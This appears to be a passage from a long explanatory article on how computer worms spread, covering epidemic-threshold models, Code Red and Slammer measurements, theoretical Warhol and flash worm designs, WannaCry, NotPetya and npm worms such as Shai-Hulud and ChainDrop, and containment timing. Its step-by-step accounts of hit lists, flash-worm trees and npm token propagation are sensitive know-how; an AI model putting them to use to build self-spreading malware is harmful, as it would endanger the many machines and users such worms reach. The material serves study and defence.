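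Another problem is that they compare *I* with the number of infected machines that scanned two small networks in each hour. At 11 probes a second, a machine hits a network of 65,536 addresses only about 0.6 times an hour. If congestion had really cut the scan rate, many infectious machines would have missed both networks, and the hourly count would have fallen even with *I* unchanged.

Much of the decline could also be due to people switching off their computers at the end of the day, as they did during the August outbreak. On 19 July, 20:00 UTC was late afternoon on the American east coast, and the United States had 44% of the infected machines. A desktop switched off for the night looks like a repaired one, at least until the next morning.

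### When an outbreak dies out

If people clean infected machines fast enough, a worm disappears. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM worked out the condition in 1991, when viruses travelled mostly on disks that people passed to one another. They drew computers as points in a directed graph, a network of arrows, with an arrow from one computer to another that it could infect. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, write their equation as

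d*η*/d*t* = *β*⟨*k*⟩*η*(1 − *η*/*N*) − *δη*

In this equation *η* is the number of infected machines, *β* the infection rate along one arrow, *δ* the cleaning rate and ⟨*k*⟩ the average number of arrows per machine. A cleaned machine can catch the virus again. The infection dies out if *β*/*δ* is below the epidemic threshold, 1/⟨*k*⟩. Above the threshold, the number of infected machines settles at *N*(1 − *δ*/(*β*⟨*k*⟩)).

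Kephart and White later compared such models with incident records from a large group of PCs. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) argues that most known viruses are rare partly because they are below the epidemic threshold. Real viruses also spread more slowly than exponentially, which is consistent with people exchanging software mainly within small groups.

In a random-scanning worm outbreak, every vulnerable machine can infect every other, so *β*⟨*k*⟩ equals *K*. For the worm to die out from the start, people would have to clean infected machines within an average of 1/*K*, which is a little over half an hour for Code Red and about nine seconds for Slammer.

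The average number of connections is misleading when a few machines have far more than the rest. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani studied such networks and derived an epidemic threshold of ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*k*²⟩, where ⟨*k*²⟩ is the average of the squared number of connections. In many of these networks ⟨*k*²⟩ keeps growing as the network grows, so the threshold shrinks towards zero and even a weakly infectious virus can persist. APS Physics' *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly* gives the example of a single server that can pass a virus to many computers at once.

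Chakrabarti and colleagues object that two networks with the same numbers of connections can be wired very differently. Their condition uses the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two machines are connected and a 0 elsewhere. The threshold is 1/*λ*₁, where *λ*₁ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Roughly, *λ*₁ is the factor by which the number of paths through the network grows with each extra step.

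In a network where one server is connected to 100 computers that aren't connected to each other, the average number of connections is about 2, so Kephart and White's threshold is about 0.5. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's is about 0.02. The largest eigenvalue is 10, which gives a threshold of 0.1. A virus with *β*/*δ* = 0.2 would die out by Kephart and White's rule but can persist by the eigenvalue rule, because the server keeps reinfecting the other computers.

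*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) extends the eigenvalue condition to a wide range of infection models, including ones in which a recovered machine becomes immune. The condition is still an approximation, because Chakrabarti and colleagues treat the infections of neighbouring machines as independent, though neighbours often infect each other. In an exact model of a finite network, every outbreak in which machines can recover ends eventually, even above the threshold, but this may take an extremely long time. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested their condition with simulated infections, partly on a real map of 11,461 internet networks. These simulations check the mathematics but do not show that an actual worm would behave this way.

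### Clusters and faulty random numbers

Clustering of vulnerable machines in the address space doesn't affect how fast a uniformly scanning worm finds them, since every address is equally likely to be its next target, but it matters a great deal for a worm that probes nearby addresses more often. Code Red II sent three-eighths of its probes to the infected machine's own block of 65,536 addresses, half to the surrounding block of 16.8 million, and the rest anywhere. If vulnerable machines are ten times as common as average in the smaller block and twice as common in the larger one, each probe is almost five times as likely to hit a vulnerable machine as a uniformly random probe.

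Staniford and colleagues thought local scanning quite successful but did not try to model it, because that required knowing how vulnerable machines cluster. Chen and colleagues did model it, and found it slower than random scanning. This would be expected if vulnerable machines were spread evenly, because each small block of addresses would hold only five or six of Code Red's 360,000 potential victims, and local probes would soon have nothing left to infect. If the machines were strongly clustered, local scanning could easily be faster. Sequential scanning departs further from the model. Blaster, a 2003 worm, scanned addresses in order and, according to Zou et al. (2006), began near its own address 40% of the time.

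Programming errors can also break the assumption that worms scan at random. All copies of the first Code Red searched the same address lists, so newly infected machines didn't speed up the search, and the number of infected machines grew linearly instead of exponentially.

Slammer's random number generator was also faulty, yet the logistic curve fits the worm's early growth. The worm's author used a common formula that multiplies the last number by 214,013 and adds a constant, but got the constant wrong and failed to clear a register. These errors confined each copy to a cycle containing only some of the internet's addresses. But each copy took its seed from the time since the machine had last started, so different copies landed in different cycles, with a probability proportional to the cycle's length. Together, the copies covered all addresses evenly, and the logistic equation requires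 only that the combined scanning be random.

### Counting the infected machines

An error in *N* leads directly to an error in *K*, and researchers usually estimate *N* by counting addresses. Staniford and colleagues avoided part of the problem by fitting their curve to the number of scans, because the number of distinct addresses recorded at a small network lags behind the outbreak.

Over longer periods, the bigger problem is that addresses are reassigned from one machine to another. Moore and colleagues compared, network by network, the total number of addresses infected by Code Red over two weeks with the largest number active at any one time. In one group of networks the two numbers were equal, as one would expect if each machine kept its address. In a much larger group, the total was up to fifteen times as high as the peak. They concluded that address counts are unreliable for periods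 longer than 24 hours.

Address translation, which lets many machines share one public address, has the opposite effect. Moore and colleagues hoped to recognise shared addresses by their unusually high probe rates, but the speeds of individual machines varied so much that only the most obvious cases stood out.

Estimates of the size of Conficker, a worm that began to spread in late 2008, differ by millions of machines because the number of infected addresses does not match the number of infected machines. Conficker remained active for years while internet providers reassigned addresses, so a running total counts many machines more than once. Code Red showed about fourteen addresses for every machine active at its peak in August 2001. At that ratio, ten million addresses would mean about 700,000 machines. But the ratio depends on how often providers reassign addresses, and Conficker also infected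 office networks where many machines share one address, so Code Red's ratio is not a reliable guide to Conficker's size. Counting over a short period reduces the double counting, but it misses machines that are switched off and still counts all the machines behind a shared address as one.

### What a good fit can establish

The August return of Code Red shows that a curve can fit even when its interpretation is wrong. Staniford and colleagues fitted the return with *K* = 0.7 per hour, down from 1.8 in July. Because the worm's code had not changed, they inferred that *N* had dropped by the same proportion and that people had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines.

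But Moore and colleagues checked machines directly and found that only about 32% had been patched by then. Patching alone would have lowered *K* to about 1.2. The worm also reached about 275,000 addresses on 1 August, over three-quarters of July's total, which is hard to reconcile with losing more than half of its potential victims. Something else must have slowed it. Some internet providers had temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers, which would have reduced the number of successful probes without repairing any machines. The logistic curve depends only on the product *sN*, so fitting it cannot distinguish fewer vulnerable machines from fewer effective scans.

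A stricter test would fix the parameters before looking at the outbreak, taking the scan rate from the worm's code and the number of vulnerable machines from a survey. Zou and colleagues say that predicting the damage from a new worm would require such a method, which they did not have. *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (Yom-Tov, Levy and Rubin, 2019) applies epidemic models to real-world malware data and includes the protection of machines. In such data, too, a model can separate the effect of protection from that of a slower attack only if researchers have measured at least one of them independently.

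## How fast a worm could spread in theory

Code Red, Slammer and Witty sent most of their packets to addresses with nothing to infect. Between 2001 and 2004, several researchers worked out how much faster a worm could spread if its author planned the outbreak in advance. Their estimates fell from about fifteen minutes to half a second.

### Where the time goes

Staniford and colleagues simulated a random-scanning worm in a population of 300,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected machine making 100 scans a second. The worm took a little under an hour to infect 99.99% of them. In the logistic equation for its spread, *K* is the rate at which each infected machine finds new victims early on. Here *K* is 100 × 300,000/2³², or about 0.007 per second, which means one victim about every 143 seconds.

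| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From 1 infected machine to 10,000 | 22 minutes |
| From 10,000 to 150,000 | 8 minutes |
| From 150,000 to 99.99% of the population | 22 minutes |

The worm starts slowly because few machines are scanning, and after 22 minutes it has infected only 3% of the population. By the end, almost 300,000 machines are sending about 30 million scans a second, enough to try every IPv4 address once in 143 seconds. But random scans hit some addresses several times and miss others, so in that time they find only about 63% of the remaining uninfected machines.

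Latency, the time a packet takes to cross the network, adds about a tenth of a second to each infection, which makes no difference at this pace. Bandwidth matters only because it limits the scan rate. Both become important once a worm no longer has to search for its victims.

### Warhol worms

In August 2001 Nicholas Weaver, then a graduate student at Berkeley, described a worm that would avoid most of the slow start and duplicated scanning. He called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's line that everyone would be famous for fifteen minutes.

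A Warhol worm gets past the slow start by carrying a hit list of 10,000 or more machines that are probably vulnerable. Whenever a copy infects a machine, it gives the new copy half of its remaining list, so the copies get through the whole list in seconds, even if only 10–20% of the machines on it are vulnerable.

To avoid duplicate scans, all copies of the worm work through the same shuffled list of addresses from different starting points. When a copy reaches a machine that is already infected, it jumps to a new random point, because another copy is likely to have scanned the next stretch. If this happens several times without a new infection, the copy stops scanning. Defenders could make clean machines appear infected, as administrators could with the Morris worm. But that would protect only the addresses that come later in the current order, and the worm could change the order for its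 next round.

In Staniford and colleagues' simulation, a Warhol worm with a hit list of 10,000 machines reached 99.99% of the 300,000 machines in roughly 15 minutes. According to the logistic equation, it would have taken about 30 minutes with the hit list alone, so coordination roughly halved the time. Science News reported that Weaver's simulation, with the same scan rate and list size, infected a million machines in as little as eight minutes, helped by the larger number of targets.

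These simulations assumed that every machine could reach every other and that all scanned at the same speed, and they left out congestion. In *What, Me Worry About Warhol Worms?*, Dyson (2001) objected that many addresses are dead or behind firewalls, that worm authors always make programming errors, and that such a worm would choke the networks it was spreading through. He expected the worm to take at least ten times as long to spread as Weaver claimed.

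Seventeen months later, Slammer infected over 90% of its victims within ten minutes. Dyson was right that a fast worm would run into congestion, and Slammer's random number generator did have errors, but neither slowed it enough to matter. Bradner (2003) wrote shortly afterwards that events had more than vindicated Staniford and colleagues. That is fair as far as speed goes, but Slammer spread quickly because it scanned about forty times as fast as the simulated worm. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, reports no sign of a hit list.

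### Flash worms

If the hit list includes every vulnerable machine, the worm doesn't need to scan. Staniford proposed such a worm in August 2001 and called it a **flash worm**. The attacker works out in advance which machine will infect which others. The plan forms a tree, with the attacker's machine at the root and each infected machine passing the worm to those below it.

The 2002 paper estimated that such a worm could infect three million web servers in under thirty seconds. In its example, each copy infects ten machines, so seven generations are enough to reach them all. The worm is 5 kilobytes long, and sending ten copies through half of a 256-kilobit-per-second connection takes about three seconds, so seven generations take about 21 seconds, plus latency.

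Security researcher Michal Zalewski doubted this. In *Re: Flash Worms*, Zalewski (2001) argued that the internet is too unreliable and varied for calculations based on an average connection. He thought it unlikely that, within two years, a worm would both reach saturation in less than 10–20 hours and attack more than a million machines. Slammer spread much faster than that but infected far fewer than a million machines.

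In *Flash Worms and congestion*, Staniford (2001) conceded that networks with badly overloaded links would lag behind, but he thought the backbone could probably carry the worm if later generations spread mostly within local networks. He also admitted there was no reliable way to simulate how the internet would respond to a given load.

### Why latency becomes the floor

Three years later, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) revisited the thirty-second estimate in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* and wrote, "We grossly over-estimated." Slammer had shown that a whole worm could fit in one 404-byte packet. A fast machine can send hundreds of such packets before the first one arrives, so a broad tree with few generations works better than the original seven-generation tree.

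Their tree has two levels. The attacker's machine infects 9,260 relays, and each relay infects 107 more machines, for a total of 1,000,080. Each address takes up four bytes, so a packet with the worm and a relay's 107 targets is 832 bytes long. With the attacker's machine sending 750 megabits a second and an average latency of 103 milliseconds, the steps take:

- about 80 milliseconds to send the 9,260 packets to the relays
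- 103 milliseconds for the last of these packets to arrive
- about 40 milliseconds for a relay to send its 107 packets
- 103 milliseconds for the last of those to arrive

That adds up to about 330 milliseconds, of which 206 are latency. If the attacker's machine infected every target directly, there would be only one crossing, but sending a million packets would take 4.3 seconds. Adding a third level would slow the worm down, because it would add 103 milliseconds for another crossing and save at most about 80 milliseconds of sending time. All million addresses would still have to leave the attacker's machine, which takes over 40 milliseconds.

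Even on a perfect network, a worm would take a noticeable time to reach distant computers, because light needs about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre.

The calculation uses averages, but some packets take much longer than 103 milliseconds, so Staniford and colleagues also ran a simulation. It drew latencies from 182 million measurements made in February 2004 and relay speeds from the fastest 5% of machines that Witty had infected. Over 100 runs, the worm took an average of 510 milliseconds to reach 95% of the machines and 1.2 seconds to reach 99%. The rest took longer because some parts of the internet were poorly connected.

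A worm that must open a connection before sending anything needs an extra round trip for each infection, which triples the latency. In the simulation, it reached 95% in 1.3 seconds and 99% in 3.3 seconds.

| Design | Vulnerable machines | Delay it removes | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scanning, 100 scans a second | 300,000 | None | Just under an hour |
| Warhol worm, 100 scans a second | 300,000 | Most of the slow start and duplicated scans | About 15 minutes |
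| Flash worm, seven levels (2002) | 3 million | All scanning | Under 30 seconds |
| Flash worm, two levels, with connections (2004) | 1 million | Scanning and most of the sending time | 1.3 seconds for 95% |
| Flash worm, two levels, single packets (2004) | 1 million | The same, plus the wait for a connection | 0.51 seconds for 95% |

### How far to trust half a second

The relays in this simulation were faster than the paper suggests. It describes their connections as about 1 megabit per second, but the simulated rate of 2,700 packets a second requires about 8.7 megabits per second. The best number of targets per relay comes out at 107 only with the higher figure, so the error probably comes from confusing bits with bytes. The error doesn't change the conclusion. At 1 megabit per second, a relay would need about 350 milliseconds instead of 40, and the simple calculation would still give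 well under a second. At the higher speed, total traffic would be around 80 gigabits per second rather than the paper's 10, which is still only half of Slammer's peak.

The attacker's machine is a stronger assumption, since few machines in 2004 could send 750 megabits a second. In *On the trade-off between speed and resiliency of Flash worms*, Ha and Ngo found in simulations that a different tree could be faster, even from a source with much less bandwidth. In *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, Nicol (2006) kept the original bandwidths and nearly doubled the speed for a million machines by changing the order in which the copies go out. So half a second isn't the lower limit under these assumptions, though both results are also calculations about a worm that nobody has released.

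Errors in the list slow the worm's spread more than slow connections do. The worm misses only one machine if a vulnerable machine is left off the list, but if a relay is not vulnerable, it also misses the 107 machines below that relay. Staniford and colleagues assume that a share *σ* of the entries is wrong and that errors are equally likely everywhere in the tree. A machine on the second level catches the worm only if both it and its relay are vulnerable, which has probability (1 − *σ*)². With 10% of the entries wrong, 19% of the second-level addresses stay uninfected. Addresses that were never vulnerable make up 10 of those 19 percentage points, so failed relays account for only 9.

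Deep trees are much more fragile. If every machine infects two others, it takes 19 generations to reach a million machines, and a machine at the bottom depends on every machine in the chain above it. With 5% of the entries wrong, the worm would reach only about 38% of the bottom level, and with 20% wrong, about 1%. The paper finds that infecting every machine by two routes helps a lot, but at 20% the worm still reaches only half of the machines it should. Ha and Ngo describe the general problem that protecting against failures requires extra transmissions, which take time.

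This error model leaves out relays that become infected but can't pass the worm on. Staniford had agreed in 2001 that filtering outgoing connections from servers would be an excellent defence against flash worms. A web server mostly answers requests and seldom needs to open connections to unfamiliar machines, so such a filter would rarely interfere with its work. If half of the relays were behind such filters, half of the second level would escape infection, however accurate the worm's target list was.

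### How close real outbreaks came

Slammer matched the Warhol worm's speed using only random scanning. Witty may have started from a hit list, but the Army's network sensors explain its fast start at least as well. Such a list would also have covered only about 1% of Witty's victims.

Staniford and colleagues knew of no flash worm as of October 2004, and none of the well-known outbreaks since then fits the design. A network telescope would probably miss a flash worm, but a million newly infected machines would be hard to overlook for long, so a secret flash worm of that size seems unlikely. A flash worm that attacked a few thousand machines could more easily have gone unrecognised.

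The most likely reason is that the extra speed isn't worth the effort. The attacker needs a nearly complete list of vulnerable machines, which goes out of date as owners patch them and providers reassign addresses. Finishing in a second instead of ten minutes gains almost nothing against human defenders, who took about an hour to start blocking Slammer. The extra speed would help against automatic defences, but few networks had any that could stop a worm in ten minutes. Many attackers also want to keep access to the machines they break into, and a sudden burst of infections draws attention to all of them at once.

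### Contagion worms

Staniford and colleagues also described the opposite strategy in 2002. A **contagion worm** spreads over the ordinary connections people make, without ever searching for victims. In their simplest example, an infected web server infects its visitors' browsers, and those browsers infect the other servers their users visit. This requires one vulnerability in the server software and another in the browser.

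A worm would need to exploit only one flaw to spread through a file-sharing network, because every participant runs the same program as both client and server. In November 2001, Staniford and colleagues recorded the traffic of KaZaA and a related file-sharing program at a large university. About 5,800 machines on campus exchanged data with 9 million outside addresses that month. If a single flaw had affected all of these programs, and a worm had started on every campus machine that used them, it could have reached all 9 million addresses within the month without making any unusual connections.

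Staniford and colleagues consider about 9 million computers a reasonable estimate, but that is probably too high. At Code Red's ratio of about fourteen addresses per machine, 9 million addresses would mean roughly 640,000 computers. But the estimate counts only direct contacts with the university, and infected computers outside it would have spread the worm to others that never connected to the university.

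A contagion worm could have spread in days rather than months. The campus machines communicated with an average of about 1,550 new addresses each that month, or around 50 a day. Early in Code Red's spread, each infected machine found about 43 victims a day. But campus machines were probably much busier than home computers on modems, and some of the new addresses belonged to machines they had already contacted under a different address, so a contagion worm would likely have spread more slowly than Code Red.

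People would have had time to respond to a worm like this, but little reason to suspect it was there. Alarms that look for failed connections or sudden bursts of traffic would not have gone off, since the worm's only effect on traffic was to add some data to transfers that were often large already. Detecting the worm in network traffic would have required a monitor that understood KaZaA's own protocol, and Staniford and colleagues knew of no intrusion detection system that included such a monitor.

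## Worms that spread through trusted connections

Large scanning outbreaks became rarer after the mid-2000s. Several of the most damaging worms since then have found new targets much as the Morris worm did, by using the passwords, accounts and connections on machines they had already infected.

### Why scanning outbreaks became rarer

Random scanning only finds machines that accept unsolicited connections, and far fewer did after 2003. In August 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default, so the computer ignored connection requests from outside. Home routers that share one address among several computers had a similar effect, because they normally discard an incoming packet unless a computer behind them started the exchange.

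If firewalls and routers had hidden 99% of Slammer's 75,000 victims, an infected machine would have needed about 24 minutes, instead of 14 seconds, to find another. The worm could also have infected only 750 machines.

Automatic updates repaired many machines like the office desktops that Code Red infected, whose owners would never have installed a patch themselves. Attackers' motives also changed. Criminals who used botnets to send spam or steal passwords had good reason to avoid worms that attracted attention. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

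Worms never stopped scanning altogether. Conficker scanned for computers with a Windows flaw, and later versions also guessed passwords on office networks and copied themselves to USB sticks, which got them past firewalls. In 2016, Mirai scanned for cameras and home routers that still had their factory passwords.

### WannaCry

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, began to spread on Friday 12 May 2017 through a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. It used EternalBlue, an exploit from the US National Security Agency that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March. Infected machines scanned random internet addresses and their own local networks, so once one computer inside a hospital had the worm, the hospital's outer firewall could not stop it from spreading to others on the same network.

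In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins describes how he halted the WannaCry worm. He came home from lunch at about 2:30 pm, obtained a copy of the worm and ran it on a test machine. It tried to contact an internet domain that nobody owned, so he registered it. By then WannaCry had been spreading for at least five and a half hours.

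Each copy of WannaCry tried to connect to this domain before doing anything else. It exited if the connection succeeded, and otherwise encrypted the files and went on spreading. Hutchins thinks its developers meant this as a defence against analysts, whose test systems often answer requests for any domain, including ones that don't exist. Once he owned the domain, every new copy that could reach it exited.

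Hutchins registered the domain as a matter of routine. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, because infected machines that contact a domain reveal how many there are and where. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that someone was bound to register this one. It was luck that the registration also stopped WannaCry. Hutchins only found out that evening, after an employee had wrongly told him that it had set off the encryption. Another program, Necurs, uses a more careful version of the same test. It looks up five random domains and exits only if all five return the same address. If WannaCry had used that design, registering one domain would not have stopped it.

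The stop was also incomplete. A machine that couldn't reach the domain, perhaps because its network blocked outside connections, was as exposed as before. Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that a new sample appeared on 15 May with a different domain, which Check Point registered. Fortunately, whoever made the sample had left the check in place.

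### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers had broken into the servers of the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program, and sent the worm to its customers as an update. The customers' computers accepted it because it came from a trusted supplier. The British and American governments later blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

NotPetya spread inside a company in two ways. One was EternalBlue, which worked only on unpatched machines. The other, according to InsideHook, came from Mimikatz, an older tool that reads passwords out of a computer's memory. NotPetya used these passwords to log in to other machines, including patched ones. In many companies an administrator's password works on most of the computers on the network, so one unpatched machine could be enough for NotPetya to infect the rest.

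Reports that companies lost whole networks within minutes come mostly from interviews with people who were there, so they are less certain than the measurements of Slammer, but they are plausible. If every infected machine infects one more each minute, the number of infected machines doubles every minute and passes 10,000 in about 14 minutes.

The losses are uncertain too. Fortune (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk put the cost of replacing its ruined computers, which numbered in the tens of thousands, at as much as $300 million. The usual figure for total losses, $10 billion, comes from WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). In a passage that Xanni (2018) quotes, WIRED attributes the figure to a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, previously President Trump's most senior cybersecurity official, confirmed to the magazine.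 It is therefore a government estimate made public by a journalist, not a sum of audited losses.

A WIRED list, reproduced in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya*, also names six multinationals that each had nine-figure costs, including Maersk and the drug company Merck. Even if the five besides Maersk each lost just under $1 billion, the six together would have lost less than $5.3 billion. Nearly half of the estimate, at a minimum, must therefore be losses at other organisations, which are harder to check.

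### How one account infects hundreds of packages

The attackers behind NotPetya had to break into one software supplier by hand, but since September 2025, worms have moved from one supplier to the next on their own. Most have spread through npm, the largest public collection of ready-made JavaScript code, which the code-hosting company GitHub owns.

Programmers publish code on npm in packages, and most packages rely on others, which npm fetches automatically. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites research showing that anyone who installs an average package is trusting 79 packages from other people. A package can include a script that npm runs during installation, with all the permissions of the person installing it. Only 2.2% of packages have such a script, but an attacker can add one to a package that doesn't.

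The worms spread as follows:

1. An attacker takes over the account of a maintainer, the person who looks after a package, and publishes a new version with a malicious install script.
2. A programmer or an automatic build server installs this version, and the script searches the machine for passwords and tokens. A token is a kind of password that lets a program act for its owner.
3. If the script finds a token for publishing on npm, it looks up which packages the owner maintains.
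4. It downloads those packages, adds the worm, raises their version numbers and publishes them under the owner's name.
5. The next person to install one of them starts the process again.

Slammer had to try about 57,000 addresses for each victim. A package worm with a working token doesn't need to search, because npm lists the owner's packages and the token usually lets the worm change all of them. In May 2026, attackers who had taken over one account published 637 malicious versions of 317 packages in 22 minutes, or about one every two seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026).

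The worm can't reach another owner's packages until someone with a token to publish them installs an infected package. Build servers shorten this wait because they automatically install packages many times a day. SANDWORM_MODE, an npm worm from February 2026, waited 48 to 96 hours on an ordinary computer before it started to spread but didn't wait at all on a build server, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026). Many build servers are deleted within minutes, so if the worm had waited there, it could have been deleted before it spread.

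### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Shai-Hulud, named after the sandworms in the *Dune* novels, was the first of these npm worms to infect hundreds of packages. On 16 September 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages. A week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 500 in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September. According to *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the company removed over 500 packages and made npm reject uploads containing known traces of the worm. The upload block was a fixed obstacle, like the directory that Purdue's staff created in 1988, and it worked because the worm couldn't change its own code.

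Shai-Hulud's developers could change its code, however. Shai-Hulud 2.0 appeared in November 2025 and infected 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads, according to Datadog figures in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It was programmed to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) says that attackers can keep some stolen tokens and start a new outbreak weeks or months later, so removing every infected package doesn't end the danger. In May 2026, people claiming to belong to a group called TeamPCP published the worm's source code, and copycats followed.

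Infected machines are harder to count than infected packages. The worms sometimes post stolen data in new public repositories (project folders on GitHub) under the victim's account, and in May 2026 more than 2,500 repositories carried the marker of one variant. The security company StepSecurity treats that figure as the minimum number of machines or build systems whose data was stolen. But the figure could be too high, because one stolen token can be used to create several repositories, or too low, because the worm created repositories only when its other ways of sending data failed.

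### ChainDrop

The best-documented of these outbreaks is ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud 2.0 that spread on 4 August 2026. The attackers had taken over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a data-storage package with about 150 million downloads a week. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, gives most of these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Since first release |
|---|---|---|
| 09:35 | Infected version of keyv appears on npm | – |
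| 09:38 | First infected package from another owner | 3 minutes |
| 10:17 | First public alarm | 43 minutes |
| 10:39 | npm begins removing infected versions | 64 minutes |
| About 11:15 | npm restores the previous version of keyv | 100 minutes |
| 13:20 | Last infected release in Likhith's count | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| 18:10 | Two infected releases are still available as the latest versions | 8 hours 35 minutes |

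The first jump took only three minutes. People and build servers download keyv about 15,000 times a minute, so one of them may have had a publishing token, but the attackers may also have started with tokens they already held. There was a chance to stop the release. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) found a comment, posted from the maintainer's own account 27 minutes before the release, that warned against publishing anything until someone had investigated. It is unclear who wrote the comment.

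Likhith counted 444 packages and 2,212 infected versions. Integrity360 reports a similar count from the security company Socket, with 452 packages and 2,251 versions. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* quotes a third company, Aikido, which found 868 packages and 1,381 versions, so the number in the headline refers to versions, not packages.

Many reports also cite two billion monthly downloads, as does Muncaster (2026), *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. This figure is the packages' normal traffic and is a poor measure of how many machines the worm infected. At its usual rate, keyv would have been downloaded about 1.5 million times in the 100 minutes before npm restored the old version, and many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions.

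Automated publishing helped the attackers in two ways. After the first Shai-Hulud, GitHub had urged projects to adopt trusted publishing, which gives a project's build system short-lived permission to publish, so there is no lasting token to steal. The attackers who infected keyv didn't need to steal a token. They changed the source code on GitHub, and the project's own release system built and published the infected version. That version also came with a valid provenance certificate, which records the source code and build process behind a package. Likhith points out that such a certificate can't prove that anyone authorised the change.

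Most of the other packages were infected using stolen tokens. Datadog found that ChainDrop used an npm token only if the token allowed publishing without a second login step, such as a code or a security key. Projects issue such tokens so that their build systems can publish without a person present. If a project had required a person to confirm every release, the worm could not have used that project's token.

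Of the 433 packages that the worm infected after the first 11, 385 belonged to six publisher names, including 141 that belonged to ServiceTitan. The package count therefore depends heavily on how many packages the victims owned. A company that installed keyv but published nothing on npm could still lose its passwords, though it couldn't spread the worm through npm.

### Detection and removal

StepSecurity says its software flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes, but npm took over an hour to start removing them. Part of the delay may be deliberate, because GitHub scans every new version on npm but has a person confirm each detection before it acts. GitHub argues that with over 30,000 packages published a day, even a 1% false alarm rate would block hundreds of legitimate releases daily. The scans also miss some malware. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September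 2026 Aikido found an already documented version of the worm in four new npm releases.

Researchers caught another release much sooner. On 8 October 2026 they identified an infected package from the software company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The package usually had 12,000 downloads a week, so only about a dozen people or build servers would have downloaded it by then. Keyv would have had almost 170,000 downloads in the same 11 minutes.

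A less conspicuous worm can last much longer. Later that month, the security company JFrog found one called testmetest in 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that traces of the worm dated back to July, and that it hid in files of about 13 megabytes, too large for GitHub's code search to index.

GitHub has also tried to slow the spread of infected packages. It says that since July 2026, its update tool Dependabot has by default waited until a release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. That delay would have been long enough to avoid the infected releases of ChainDrop's first 11 packages, which were all back to safe versions within nine hours.

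Once a machine has run the worm, the usual response is to cancel the stolen tokens immediately. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) warns against doing this with ChainDrop, because the worm leaves behind a program that checks whether the token still works and attacks if it doesn't. In the Tensorlake version, this attack could wipe the user's files. Defenders therefore have to remove the program before cancelling the token, and the attackers can go on using the token in the meantime.

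## Automated detection and containment of worms

Administrators took about an hour to start blocking Slammer, and npm took 64 minutes to start removing ChainDrop's packages. Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how quickly the worm spreads and on what the defence blocks.

### How much time a defence has

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated two ways of containing a worm. With address blocking, networks drop all traffic from a list of infected addresses. With content filtering, they drop every packet that contains a **signature**, a string of bytes that occurs in the worm but rarely in ordinary traffic.

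The simulated worm resembled Code Red. It sent 10 probes a second and could infect 360,000 vulnerable machines. In the first simulations, every machine on the internet took part in the defence. A defence succeeded if, in 95 of 100 runs, it kept the worm to 1% of the vulnerable machines for 24 hours. Moore and colleagues did not judge defences by their average results because chance strongly affects a worm's early spread. Without any defence, the worm infected an average of 55% of the vulnerable machines in four hours, but in 5% of the runs it infected more than 80%.

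Address blocking had to react within 20 minutes, and content filtering within two hours. Both limits follow from the growth rate *K*. An infected machine takes 1/*K* on average to find its first victim, which here is 2³²/(10 × 360,000) seconds, or about 20 minutes. Address blocking, like cleaning, has to deal with each infected machine separately, so it ends the outbreak only if it takes less than 1/*K* per machine.

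A signature stops all copies of the worm at once, so it only has to arrive before the worm infects 1% of the population, or 3,600 machines. Starting from one machine, the worm takes ln(3,600)/*K* to infect that many, or about 2 hours 40 minutes on average, and less in runs where it happens to find vulnerable machines sooner.

The same formulas give the limits for Slammer, using the published fit of 6.7 new infections a minute per machine.

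| Worm | Share infected at most | Address blocking | Content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 10 probes a second | 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| Same population, 100 probes a second | 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Slammer (calculated from *K*) | 1% | 9 seconds | About 1 minute |

An hour would therefore have been enough for a signature against Code Red, but far too long for Slammer.

### Gaps in coverage

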